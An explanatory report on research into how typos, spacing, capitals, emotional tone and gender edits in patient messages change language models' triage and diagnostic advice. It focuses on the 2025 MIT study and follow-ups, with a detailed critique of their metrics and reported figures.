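# How typos, formatting and informal language change the medical advice of language models

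## Irrelevant features of a medical message and how their effect is measured

Language models now answer medical questions for patients and draft clinical text for doctors. Their advice can change when someone rewords, misspells or reformats a message, even though the clinical facts stay the same. Researchers measure this by giving a model two versions of the same case and comparing its recommendations.

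A patient might write to a clinic:

> I have had a dull ache in my left calf since Tuesday. It is a bit swollen and feels warm. I flew home from Lisbon on Sunday. Should I see someone?

The same patient, typing in a hurry on a phone, might send this instead:

> i have had a dull ache in my left calf sinse tuesday. its a bit swolen and feels warm. i flew home from lisbon on sunday. shoud i see somone?

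Both messages describe an aching, swollen, warm calf a few days after a flight. These are possible signs of a blood clot in a deep vein, so a clinician would normally want the leg examined soon. The spelling is irrelevant to whether there is a clot. If a model answers the clean message with "see a doctor today" and the misspelled one with "rest the leg and wait", at least one answer is wrong, unless the case is so borderline that either is acceptable.

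### Where models give this kind of advice

Consumer chatbots reach the most people. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In January the figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number of health-related messages in the billions per week.

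Much of that traffic is about matters other than whether to seek care, such as what a lab result means or how to deal with an insurer. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A changed recommendation matters most directly to that 15%. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

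Models also draft replies to patients who message their clinic through its secure online portal, and a bad draft reaches the patient only if a clinician approves it. NYU Langone reported that portal messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, which makes such drafts appealing. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians said their practice used them, up from 9% in 2024. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts.

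Clinicians also ask language models questions themselves, for decision support. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, grew from 355 active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a JAMA study described in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* A third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. In the AMA poll, 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist with diagnosis.

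These figures show how many people an effect of wording could reach. Its size in the models people use today is uncertain, because most of the published experiments tested older or smaller ones. The best-known study, from MIT in 2025, included GPT-4, whereas ChatGPT's free users had GPT-5.5 Instant by July 2026.

### Surface features, perturbations and invariance

A *surface feature* is anything about how a message is written, as opposed to the clinical facts it contains. Surface features include spelling, spacing, capitals, tone and register, which is the variety of language used in a given situation, such as clinical prose or everyday speech. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a text that is meant to preserve its clinical facts. The misspelled calf message is a perturbation of the clean one, which is called the *baseline*.

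A model is *invariant* to a perturbation if it gives the same recommendation for the baseline and perturbed versions of every case, where both versions contain the same facts. If x is the baseline text, x′ the perturbed text and f(x) the model's recommendation, invariance means that f(x′) = f(x).

Perturbations differ in how much of the text they change, and the more words they change, the harder it is to show that the medical facts stayed the same. Character-level perturbations drop, swap or add letters, or turn capitals into lower case. Sound-alike substitutions, such as "heel" for "heal", are similar, but the misspelling is another real word. Layout changes alter only the white space, with double spaces or stray line breaks. Changes of tone and register add or replace words, such as adding "I'm not sure, but maybe" to the start of the calf message or "honestly it's killing me" to the end.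 Reformatting the whole text changes the most, for example by turning a vignette (a short description of a patient, usually in a clinician's words) into a first-person account or a bulleted list.

Researchers mostly pick perturbations that resemble what real patients write. The MIT group chose each of its nine changes to mimic someone in a vulnerable group, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience with technology, and uncertain wording represented patients with health anxiety. If these patients do write this way, a model that fails on these changes repeatedly gives worse advice to the same people, which is more serious than the same number of errors scattered at random.

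About 14% of health search queries contain a typo, according to earlier research cited in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). Joshi, Mehta and colleagues add that people looking for health information are often tired, sick or cognitively impaired. A message to a chatbot is usually longer than a search query, which leaves more room for mistakes.

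### Why "clinically irrelevant" is a judgement

Double spaces and lower case are easy to judge irrelevant. A great many healthy people type that way, so a clinician can learn almost nothing from the habit.

Garbled typing, unlike an ordinary misspelling such as "swolen", can be a symptom. Sudden trouble finding or forming words is a recognised sign of stroke, and it can show in text as well as in speech. If someone who wrote normally an hour ago sends a message whose words no longer fit together, a model would be wrong to ignore the change, although a model that receives only one message can't know how the patient usually writes. A possible symptom is a reason for more urgent advice, so garbled typing can hardly justify telling the patient to stay at home.

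Hedging is harder to classify as irrelevant. The "I think" in "I think my chest felt tight" may be politeness or an anxious habit, in which case it should not change the advice. It may also express real doubt about whether the chest was tight, and a clinician could then reasonably give the symptom less weight or ask about it again. Remarks that play symptoms down raise the same problem. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, tended to suggest less urgent care when patients minimised their symptoms or mentioned family or friends who did. A patient's own "it's not that bad" is some evidence about severity and a friend's opinion is weaker evidence, but neither changes a blood test result. It is arguable whether the model was wrong to react at all, and there is no agreed answer to the more useful question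 of how much its advice should have changed.

The MIT group also removed or swapped gender markers. Sex affects which diagnoses are likely, most obviously where pregnancy is possible, so these changes are a valid test only when sex doesn't affect the decision.

Longer rewrites can unintentionally add facts. For example, a vignette might read "chest pain for two hours", while in the first-person version the patient says the pain began while she was digging in the garden. Pain that starts with exertion suggests a heart problem, so the two versions no longer describe the same case.

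Deleting words causes the opposite problem, because it can remove information the answer depends on. One sample question from Joshi and colleagues concerns how the drug voxelotor affected a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the whites of the eyes, and overall quality of life. The version with words removed keeps "scleral" but drops "icterus", so it no longer names the symptom. A model that answers this version differently hasn't failed a test of invariance. Deletion is still worth studying because patients do leave things out, but it tests how a model handles missing information.

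### Why identical text can get different answers

Even if the two calf messages produce different advice, the misspelling may not be the cause, because a model can answer the same text differently on two runs.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and, in most products, draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the top candidates. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, that chance approaches 100%.

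Researchers often set the temperature to zero for this reason, which helps but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping affects how numbers get rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the recommendation differs between two versions of the same case. *Re-run noise* is the flip rate when the model receives the identical text twice. *Excess flips* are the flip rate minus the re-run noise, an estimate of the effect of the wording itself.

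Suppose a researcher has 200 patient messages. She gives the model each clean message twice, and the recommendation differs in 12 cases, so re-run noise is 6%. She then compares the recommendations for the clean and misspelled versions and finds that 30 differ, a flip rate of 15%. Excess flips are the difference, 9 percentage points or 18 messages. If she published only the 15%, she would overstate the effect by two thirds. The subtraction doesn't show which of the 30 changes the misspellings caused, since any one of them might have happened anyway.

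It also has a blind spot, which a little algebra brings out. Suppose there are two possible recommendations and the runs are independent. For one patient, let the model recommend a visit with probability p on the clean text and q on the misspelled text. Then:

- two runs on the clean text differ with probability 2p(1 − p);
- a clean run and a misspelled run differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p);
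- the excess is therefore (q − p)(1 − 2p).

If p is one half, the excess is zero whatever q is, even if the misspellings reduce the patient's chance of a visit to zero. Researchers can easily correct this by also running the misspelled text twice and subtracting the average of the two texts' noise rates. The excess is then (p − q)², which is zero only when the wording makes no difference to the chance of a visit.

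### Consistency, accuracy and direction

Flip rates measure *consistency*, and computing them doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Accuracy* is the share of recommendations that match a reference label, which is the answer that one or more clinicians have judged correct. *Direction* is whether the changed advice moved towards more care or less. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

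An invented example with 100 patients shows how much they can differ. Half of the patients need to be seen, and half can safely stay at home.

| | Clean messages | Misspelled messages |
|---|---|---|
| Told to come in, of the 50 who need to be seen | 45 | 35 |
| Told to come in, of the 50 who can stay at home | 15 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations, of 100 | 80 | 80 |

Accuracy is 80% in both columns because two changes in the errors cancel. *Under-triage*, advising less care than the reference judgement calls for, rises from 5 patients to 15, while *over-triage*, advising more, falls from 15 to 5. If no patient was advised to seek more care because of their spelling, then 20 were advised to seek less. The advice improved for ten of them, who didn't need a visit. The other ten needed a visit but were no longer advised to have one.

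Abinitha Gourabathina, who led the MIT study, told MIT News that failing to recommend a visit a patient needs does much more harm than recommending an unnecessary one. Tests of overall accuracy would probably miss many of the study's worst results, such as patients with a serious condition being told to look after themselves.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the advice changes from clinic to home for five patients and from home to clinic for five others, the share told to come in stays the same, even though ten patients received different advice. A study therefore has to count the changes in each direction separately. Consistency alone doesn't show that a model gives good advice either. A model that sends every patient to the emergency department is useless, yet it has a flip rate of zero and never under-triages anyone.

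This makes published results hard to compare. Joshi and colleagues scored each model against correct answers and labelled a result "stable" when performance fell by less than 5% of its original level. Many individual answers could change without performance falling that far, as in the table above, so a "stable" score in one study and a high flip rate in another may reflect the same behaviour.

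## The 2025 MIT study: nine ways of rewriting a patient's message

The best-known experiment on this problem started as a study of gender. Abinitha Gourabathina, a graduate student at MIT, was swapping the gender cues in patient notes when she noticed that formatting errors, such as extra white space, also changed the models' replies, according to MIT News. To study this effect, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways, gave the originals and the rewrites to four language models, and counted how often the advice changed. They presented the paper, *The Medium is the Message*, in June 2025 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability.

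For all nine rewrites, the advice on whether to stay at home changed more often than random variation between runs could explain. It is less clear whether the advice moved towards less care, and the published results on this are more mixed than the press coverage suggested.

### The patients and the models

In the first of two tests, models advised patients who had written in with a question. The cases came from two collections. OncQA pairs 100 GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients' records with a short question from each patient. In one case, a 51-year-old woman on immunotherapy for melanoma asks whether her new rash is a side effect. The other collection contains 175 longer, messier posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. One post of several hundred words describes a first seizure, a nurse practitioner who insisted it was a faint, and a migraine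 less than three weeks later.

To make gender irrelevant, the researchers removed cases of ovarian cancer, prostate cancer and other conditions tied to one sex. This left 61 OncQA cases and 147 Reddit posts, 208 in all. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the total as 225 and use that figure to calculate the number of replies, without explaining the difference.

The filter may have let through some cases where sex matters. One of the paper's sample posts comes from a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters who asks when she would need medicine to prevent strokes. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score that doctors have long used for that decision, adds a point for being female. If the post stayed in the data, a model may have been right to change its answer after a gender swap.

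In the second test, models had to name a diagnosis. The test started with 2,000 written cases with known answers. Of these, 1,800 came from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 200 from dermatology. After the same kind of filtering, 1,333 cases remained.

The four models were GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B (with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters), and Palmyra-Med, a 20-billion-parameter model built for medicine. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures below come from models several generations older than the ones patients use now.

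### How the researchers made the nine rewrites

Llama-3-8B wrote four of the nine versions on instruction. Simple text-editing rules produced the other five.

| Rewrite | Method | Example from the melanoma case |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped | Llama-3-8B | "female" becomes "male", "she" becomes "he" |
| Gender-removed | Llama-3-8B | "female" becomes "individual", "she" becomes "they" |
| Uncertain | Llama-3-8B adds hedges | "I think I've developed a rash" |
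| Colorful | Llama-3-8B adds exclamations and intensifiers | "Oh god, I've developed a rash" |
| Exclamation | Rule: every full stop becomes an exclamation mark | "the past few days!" |
| Typo | Rule: insert or replace a letter at 3% of positions | "the pastV feWw days" |
| Whitespace | Rule: insert one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | "developed" breaks in two |
| Lowercase | Rule: all letters lower case | "i've developed a rash" |
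| Uppercase | Rule: all letters upper case | "I'VE DEVELOPED A RASH" |

In the OncQA cases, the researchers changed the spelling, spacing or tone of only the patient's message and left the medication list and diagnosis unchanged.

This rule inserts random letters, sometimes capitals, into words, so the typos don't look much like human ones. People hit a neighbouring key, double a letter or spell a word the way it sounds. In the sample message, the rule damages four words out of 30. The result resembles a corrupted file at least as much as a message from a patient with limited English. Gourabathina and colleagues did intend these edits to cover electronic formatting errors too, and they tuned the 3% and 1.5% rates to be realistic but noticeable.

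The model-written versions change more than their labels suggest. The gender swap of the seizure post turned the patient's boyfriend into a girlfriend, but it also turned the female nurse practitioner into a man. The colorful version of the rash message includes an exclamation mark, so it partly overlaps with the exclamation rewrite. Colorful language also lengthened the text more than any other rewrite, from an average of 115 words to 132 for OncQA cases and from 175 to 193 for Reddit posts. In an OncQA case, all of the extra words go into the patient's message, which may be only two sentences long. The uncertain version of the rash message has the patient say that she *thinks* she has a rash, a hedge that a clinician might reasonably follow up.

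The researchers say they checked Llama-3-8B's rewrites manually, but they don't report how many they read, who read them or how many they rejected, so readers can't tell how often the model added or lost a medical fact. The appendix prints one OncQA message in all nine versions and one Reddit post with the gender swapped. The five rule-based rewrites are the cleanest evidence in the study because they don't depend on the manual check. Changing capitals to lower case, for example, can't introduce a new symptom.

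### Turning a reply into yes or no

Each model was prompted to act as a primary care physician, or as an oncologist for the cancer cases. It had to decide whether it had enough information, then either recommend treatment or list what else it needed from the patient's record. Each model answered each message three times at a temperature of 0.7, with a different random seed (the starting value for the random draws) each time.

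Llama-3-8B then read every reply and answered three questions about it:

- MANAGE: does the reply tell the patient to manage at home?
- VISIT: does it tell the patient to come in to a clinic, urgent care or the emergency department?
- RESOURCE: does it call for a lab test, a scan, a referral or some other medical resource?

Some replies are hard to label yes or no. A reply to the rash message might recommend a moisturiser and a call to the cancer team if the rash spreads, which is advice both to manage at home and, depending on what happens, to make contact. Or the reply might contain only requests for more information, which the prompt invites. The annotator still has to choose yes or no, and a small difference in phrasing could change that choice even though a patient would do the same thing after reading either version.

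Subtracting re-run noise removes part of this problem, since the annotator will also make mistakes on repeated replies to the original text, but it wouldn't remove a systematic error. If models answer an emotional message with more reassurance, and the annotator tends to label reassurance as "manage at home", the models would appear to recommend less care than they did.

The researchers state that they verified all the annotations by hand. There were 27,000 replies (225 cases, ten versions of each, three runs and four models) and 81,000 yes-or-no answers. The researchers don't describe how they checked them or report an error rate, and they list the use of a model as annotator among the study's limitations. Llama-3-8B's overlapping roles are also a little uncomfortable, since it wrote some of the rewrites, replied to them as one of the four tested models and annotated all the replies, including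 its own.

### Three rates

For each case i, let bᵢ be the advice on the baseline text, pᵢ the advice on the rewritten text and vᵢ the clinicians' reference label. Each of these is either "care" or "less care". For VISIT and RESOURCE, "care" means yes. For MANAGE it means no, because a patient who shouldn't manage at home needs care. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, n is the number of cases, and m is the number of cases with a reference label. The three rates are then:

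- treatment shift rate: TSR = (1/n) Σ 1[pᵢ ≠ bᵢ]
- reduced care rate: RCR = (1/n) Σ 1[bᵢ = care and pᵢ = less care]
- reduced care errors rate: RCER = (1/m) Σ 1[bᵢ = care, pᵢ = less care and vᵢ = care]

The shift rate is another name for the flip rate. The reduced care rate counts only the flips towards less care, and the reduced care errors rate counts only the ones among these where the clinicians thought the patient needed care.

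The researchers also computed each rate between two runs on the original text, and they report the difference between the two rates. The excess shift rate therefore has the blind spot described in the previous section for messages on which the model is evenly split. They ran every rewrite three times, so they had the data to correct for this.

### How often the advice changed

These results from Gourabathina and colleagues are averaged over the four models and both sets of patient messages, and are given in percentage points above re-run noise. The row of plain means was calculated for this report from their nine rows.

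| Rewrite | MANAGE shift | VISIT shift | RESOURCE shift | MANAGE reduced care | VISIT reduced care | MANAGE reduced care errors | VISIT reduced care errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped | 7.82 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 5.15 | 4.07 | 5.07 | 3.29 |
| Gender-removed | 7.38 | 2.66 | 2.65 | 3.07 | 3.15 | 3.28 | 2.57 |
| Uncertain | 9.78 | 1.84 | 1.49 | 3.01 | 2.36 | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| Colorful | 12.93 | 5.42 | 6.88 | 6.52 | 3.77 | 5.90 | 3.64 |
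| Exclamation | 6.77 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 3.54 | 3.61 | 3.05 | 1.65 |
| Typo | 7.01 | 3.14 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.08 |
| Whitespace | 6.40 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 3.55 | 3.95 | 3.09 | 2.40 |
| Lowercase | 5.97 | 1.32 | 2.10 | 5.16 | 3.85 | 4.57 | 2.89 |
| Uppercase | 5.43 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 3.57 | 2.80 | 2.94 | 1.28 |
| Plain mean of the nine | 7.72 | 2.40 | 2.25 | 3.84 | 3.27 | 3.55 | 2.31 |
| Average as printed | 7.31 | 2.76 | 3.20 | 4.55 | 3.79 | 4.12 | 2.73 |

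In every column, the printed average differs from the mean of the rows, and the researchers describe no weighting that would explain the difference. The individual rows are therefore safer to quote.

Colorful language stood out, changing the MANAGE answer in 12.93% of cases beyond noise (margin of error 4.70 points). Typos (7.01%, ± 3.18 points) and whitespace (6.40%, ± 2.76 points) had smaller effects, and their margins overlap so much that the order among the weaker rewrites means little. Even capital letters, which carry no medical information, changed the MANAGE answer in more than 5% of cases.

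The answers to MANAGE changed much more than those to the other two questions, and whitespace barely changed the answers to RESOURCE (0.29, within the margin of error). The four models also agreed with each other least on MANAGE and most on RESOURCE. A likely reason is that many replies recommend a test in any case, while it is often hard to judge whether patients can look after themselves or need help.

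The researchers found 71 of the 81 results for individual rewrites statistically significant. (The table above leaves out reduced care for RESOURCE, where the effects were smallest.) However, they corrected for the nine comparisons within each question rather than for all 81, so the weakest of the starred results are less reliable. The MANAGE shifts are large compared with their margins of error, so their significance doesn't depend on this choice of correction.

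### The check at temperature zero

The researchers repeated the first test at a temperature of zero, which removes the random draw, so sampling couldn't explain any remaining changes in the advice. According to an appendix, the advice still changed in 24% of cases on average, which would strongly support the main result.

The figures in that appendix are inconsistent. In the text, the researchers take the baseline rate of change to be 0%, but the table beside it lists a baseline of 24.00% for all three questions. Typos therefore changed the MANAGE answer in 24.8% of cases if the baseline is zero, but added only 0.8 points if it is 24%. The gender swap ranks first at 32.5%, while colorful language, by far the strongest rewrite in the main test, drops to fourth at 25.5%. In all three columns, the values fall steadily in the order the rewrites are listed, which would be very unlikely in measured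 data, so an error in preparing the table seems likely. Until someone explains these problems, we can't tell from the appendix whether the effect survives at temperature zero.

Even with a clean table, zero noise would be an assumption, because a model can still give different answers to the same message at a temperature of zero. To measure the noise, the researchers would have had to run the original messages twice here too.

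### Did the advice move towards less care?

The study doesn't show the "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" that MIT News reported for all nine rewrites. The figure comes from the shift rate, which counts changes in both directions, and only three of the nine MANAGE shifts lie between 7 and 9.

The net direction can be worked out from the published rates. Every change of advice goes towards either less care or more care, so the changes towards more care equal the shift rate minus the reduced care rate. The net fall in the share of patients whom the model advises to get care is therefore:

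net fall = RCR − (TSR − RCR) = 2 × RCR − TSR

Re-run noise cancels out here, because two runs on the same text are equally likely to differ in either direction.

For colorful language on MANAGE, this gives 2 × 6.52 − 12.93, or 0.11 points. Many patients got different advice, but almost as many moved towards care as away from it. The average net change on MANAGE over all nine rewrites is nearly zero, but lowercase text moved the advice about 4 points towards staying at home, and typos moved it about 5 points towards care.

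On VISIT, by contrast, all nine rewrites lowered the share of patients told to come in, from 0.7 points for typos to 7 points for whitespace, with an average of about 4. So the study does contain evidence of reduced care, mostly in the answers about visits. These numbers are rough, because doubling the reduced care rate also doubles its margin of error, to around 4 points on MANAGE and 3 on VISIT, so most single rows could easily be noise. A drop in all nine rows is harder to dismiss, but the rows share the same patients and baseline replies, so an unusually cautious set of baseline replies would make every rewrite appear to lower the share.

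The evidence of harm from typos in particular is weak. Misspelled messages got less consistent advice in this study, but the reduced care rate on MANAGE was 0.96, with a margin of 2.64, which is not significant.

The researchers write in their abstract that accuracy degrades in ways that reduce care. They are more careful in their discussion, where they write that the differences reflect general brittleness "rather than consistent or directional effects of specific perturbations".

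The direction of the effect may also depend on the kind of answer requested. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave a similar set of models nearly the same rewrites but asked for a direct yes or no instead of a free-text reply. The models almost never advised patients to manage at home, whatever the wording.

### Errors and overall accuracy

To check which changes were mistakes, the researchers compared the advice with clinicians' responses to the same patients, keeping only the best-rated responses. These labels covered 80% of OncQA and 60% of the Reddit posts, or about 137 patients if the percentages refer to the filtered cases. The highest rate of reduced care errors was 5.90 points, for colorful language on MANAGE. With 137 patients, an average model would make this error for about eight people, who needed care according to a clinician but lost the recommendation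 when the message became more emotional.

For typos, the error rate on MANAGE (1.79) is higher than the reduced care rate (0.96), even though the errors are a subset of the reductions. This can happen because the labelled patients are only part of the whole group and because the researchers subtracted a separate noise figure from each rate.

Gourabathina and colleagues state in their discussion that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, and they conclude that it is a poor guide to how a model behaves. They are right, because changes in the errors can cancel out, as in the invented example in the previous section. According to MIT News, typos, extra white space and colorful language reduce a model's accuracy. The diagnosis test described below supports this for typos and white space, but it didn't include colorful language.

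### Women and men

The researchers also compared the effect of the rewrites on female and male patients. On VISIT, after most rewrites, the advice to women changed more often than the advice to men, moved away from a visit more often, and did so wrongly more often. On MANAGE, the advice to men was less stable, even before any rewriting, but a larger share of women were wrongly told to look after themselves. The largest gap the researchers single out is about 7 points more errors for women than for men after the whitespace rewrite. MIT News reported this as 7% more errors for female patients in general.

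The seven-point gap is large, but the sample is small. If the roughly 137 labelled patients were split evenly by sex, seven points would be about five women. The study ran four models three times each, which produced many replies about the same patients.

The women and men in the data also had different illnesses. A model's advice changes most easily on borderline cases, so if more of the women had borderline complaints, the advice to women would change more often even if gender had no effect on the model. Comparing each rewritten message with a gender-swapped copy, such as the same whitespace version written by a woman and by a man, would rule this out. The study has no such pairs because it applied the rewrites one at a time.

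In a further analysis, the researchers removed the gender markers, asked each model whether the patient was male or female, and grouped the patients by its answer. The gaps between the two groups were similar to the gaps between actual women and men. But even the most accurate model, Llama-3-8B, guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so many of the patients in the "female" group were men. MIT News described the result as women getting worse advice even with all gender cues removed, which is not quite what the analysis showed.

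The guesses do seem to follow the content of the case. GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any OncQA patient it guessed was a woman. It may have given these patients less urgent advice because it took them for women, or it may have guessed "woman" because the case seemed less serious. The data fit both explanations, and the second would create a gap between the guessed groups without any bias in the advice. The same problem affects a side experiment in which models identified people's occupations from 1,000 professional biographies. Accuracy differed by guessed gender but not by actual gender, and a model could easily have guessed the gender from the job.

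### Seven points of diagnostic accuracy

The second test used the 1,333 exam and dermatology cases and seven of the nine rewrites. It left out the uncertain and colorful rewrites because clinicians had written these cases, so there was no patient's tone to change. The models received each case in four forms: the original vignette, a single question and answer between a doctor and a patient, a longer conversation, and a summary of that conversation. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in the dialogues. It also extracted each model's diagnosis and compared it with the correct one.

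Accuracy fell in all four formats, by an average of 7.5 points on the vignettes, 6.9 on the single exchange, 7.6 on the longer conversation and 7.2 on the summary. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because rerunning the same text changes individual answers but doesn't tend to make them worse on average.

It makes sense that accuracy would fall here and not in the triage test. On a yes-or-no question, changing an answer makes a right one wrong or a wrong one right, so these changes can cancel out. A diagnosis has one right answer and many wrong ones, so changing a wrong answer usually produces another wrong one.

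Gourabathina and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The loss in the longest conversations is practically the same as on the plain vignettes. Conversation looks worse only when compared with the triage test, which used a different question and different patients.

The losses are similar across edits that have almost nothing in common, which needs explaining. A typo can damage the name of a symptom, for example, while an exclamation mark leaves every word intact. On the vignettes, the loss was 5.2 points for turning full stops into exclamation marks, 7.0 for typos, 7.7 for a gender swap, 7.7 for lower case, 8.0 for capitals and 8.7 for stray white space. Across all 28 combinations of rewrite and setting, the losses lie between 5.2 and 9.1 points.

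The models may have seen the public exam questions in training, and any edit could make a familiar question harder to recognise. This could explain the loss on the vignettes, but it fits the conversations poorly, because there a simulated patient has already retold the case in everyday words. The researchers don't specify at which stage they made the edits. If they edited the vignette before the simulated patient read it, GPT-4 would also have removed most of the typos and extra spaces when retelling the case, and the loss should have shrunk.

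Another possible explanation is that the researchers ran or scored the unedited cases differently. If the baseline came from a separate run, with slightly different cases or a more lenient comparison of diagnoses, every rewrite would appear to lose about the same number of points. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Running the original cases through the whole pipeline again would test it, since they should then lose no points. Without that check, the 7-point loss is weaker evidence than the small margins of error suggest.

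### Would any other edit have done the same?

A more general objection to the study's design is that re-running the same text shows how much the model's answers vary on their own, but not how much they change after an edit of any kind. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Compared to What?* with an example from 919 exam vignettes. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. Someone who ran only the gender experiment could mistake this general sensitivity to edits for sensitivity to gender.

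Yang and colleagues applied the test to the MedPerturb data, which contain the same four kinds of model-written rewrite. They compared each rewrite with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text, testing the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. Fourteen of the 24 combinations of rewrite, question and model showed an effect when compared with the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those effects disappeared when compared with the paraphrases. Five of 120 statistical tests stayed significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model and none for gender.

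The MIT experiment lacks a paraphrase control, so it can't show that models treat patients differently because of a swapped gender marker rather than because the wording changed at all. It can still support the claim that the advice is unstable, which doesn't require that control. Patients whose advice changes after a trivial edit are no better off if a different trivial edit would also have changed it. If anything, a model that reacts to every paraphrase is a bigger problem, since patients describe the same complaint in different words.

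The paraphrase test has limits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a clinical text can shift its emphasis. This makes the comparison too strict. They had only 100 cases, so they could have missed modest effects. They also didn't test typos, white space or capitals.

Heavier editing also changes more answers. In the same experiments, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed the smaller model's MANAGE answer in 6% of cases, and paraphrasing 60% changed it in 14%. Colorful language added more words than any other rewrite in the MIT study, so some of its 12.93-point effect probably comes from the amount of new text. But the amount of editing can't explain all the differences between rewrites, because capitals alter nearly every word and had the smallest effect on MANAGE.

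Colorful language is also the effect that later tests support best. It was the only effect that remained in the paraphrase test, and it appeared again in a study with a somewhat newer model and reference labels set by physicians. In that study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that colorful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points on the same three triage questions, although the models they tested tended to recommend care that patients didn't need.

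## The same rewritten cases judged by clinicians and by models

If doctors would also change their advice after reading a rewritten case, the rewrite probably altered something medically relevant, and a model that changes its advice isn't necessarily making a mistake. The MIT group therefore gave rewritten cases to both people and models in two further studies. MedPerturb (June 2025) used medical students, and *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) used practising physicians.

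In both studies, the researchers concluded that changes in gender and tone affect models more than people. The second study's results support this for some of its models. The first study relies on a measure of stability that can rate a perfectly consistent rater as less stable than an inconsistent one. Neither study tested typos, spacing or capitals.

### Medical students and four models

Gourabathina and colleagues built MedPerturb from 200 cases: 50 OncQA cancer messages, 50 Reddit posts, and 100 exam and dermatology vignettes. Llama-3-8B rewrote each message and post in four ways (gender-swapped, gender-removed, uncertain and colorful). GPT-4 turned each vignette into a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarised what the patient had said. Including the 200 originals, this made 800 texts.

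Three of the 36 students read each text and answered the MANAGE, VISIT and RESOURCE questions. The researchers call them clinicians, although almost a third were in their first or second year of medical school. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med-70B answered the same questions three times each. No student saw two versions of one case, so none could recognise a rewrite, but any comparison between versions also compares different students.

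The largest difference between students and models was unrelated to the rewriting. On the messages and posts, the students recommended managing at home about 37% more often than the models did, which must mean percentage points because the models' rate was close to zero. The models also recommended a test, referral or other resource almost every time.

Part of this may depend on how the researchers asked the questions. In a side experiment at temperature zero, they asked the models the three questions together instead of separately, and 11% to 21% of the answers changed, depending on the model and question. That is as large as many of the effects of rewriting in the first MIT study.

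### Mutual information and its weakness

When a model says no to nearly every patient, its average answer can hardly move, so the researchers looked for a more sensitive measure. They chose *mutual information*, which captures how well a rater's answer to the baseline predicts the answer to the rewritten version. If a is the baseline answer and b the answer after rewriting, then for each question:

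MI = Σ P(a, b) × ln[ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of cases with that pair of answers, P(a) and P(b) are the overall shares of each answer, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. If the two answers are unrelated, P(a, b) equals P(a) × P(b), so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero. The score is in nats when the logarithms are natural. The highest possible score is 0.69 nats, for a rater who says yes to half the patients and whose second answer can be predicted perfectly from the first.

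The students scored significantly higher than the models on nearly every question and rewrite, and Gourabathina and colleagues took this to mean that the students' decisions were more stable. But the score also depends on how varied a rater's answers are in the first place. Two invented raters show the problem:

| | Rater who rarely says yes | Rater with mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both versions | 2% | 35% |
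| Yes, then no | 0% | 5% |
| No, then yes | 0% | 5% |
| No to both versions | 98% | 55% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 10% |
| Mutual information | 0.10 nats | 0.35 nats |

The first rater never changes an answer but scores less than a third as high as the second, who changes one in ten. A rater who said no to everyone would score zero. On MANAGE, the models resembled the first rater and the students resembled the second, so the students could have scored higher even if the models had changed their answers less often.

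Mutual information would also be the same for a rater who reversed every answer on the rewritten cases as for one who changed none, because in both cases the first answer perfectly predicts the second.

A plain flip rate has neither defect. The researchers report one for the conversations and summaries but not for the changes of gender and tone, though anyone could calculate it for those changes from the data they have released.

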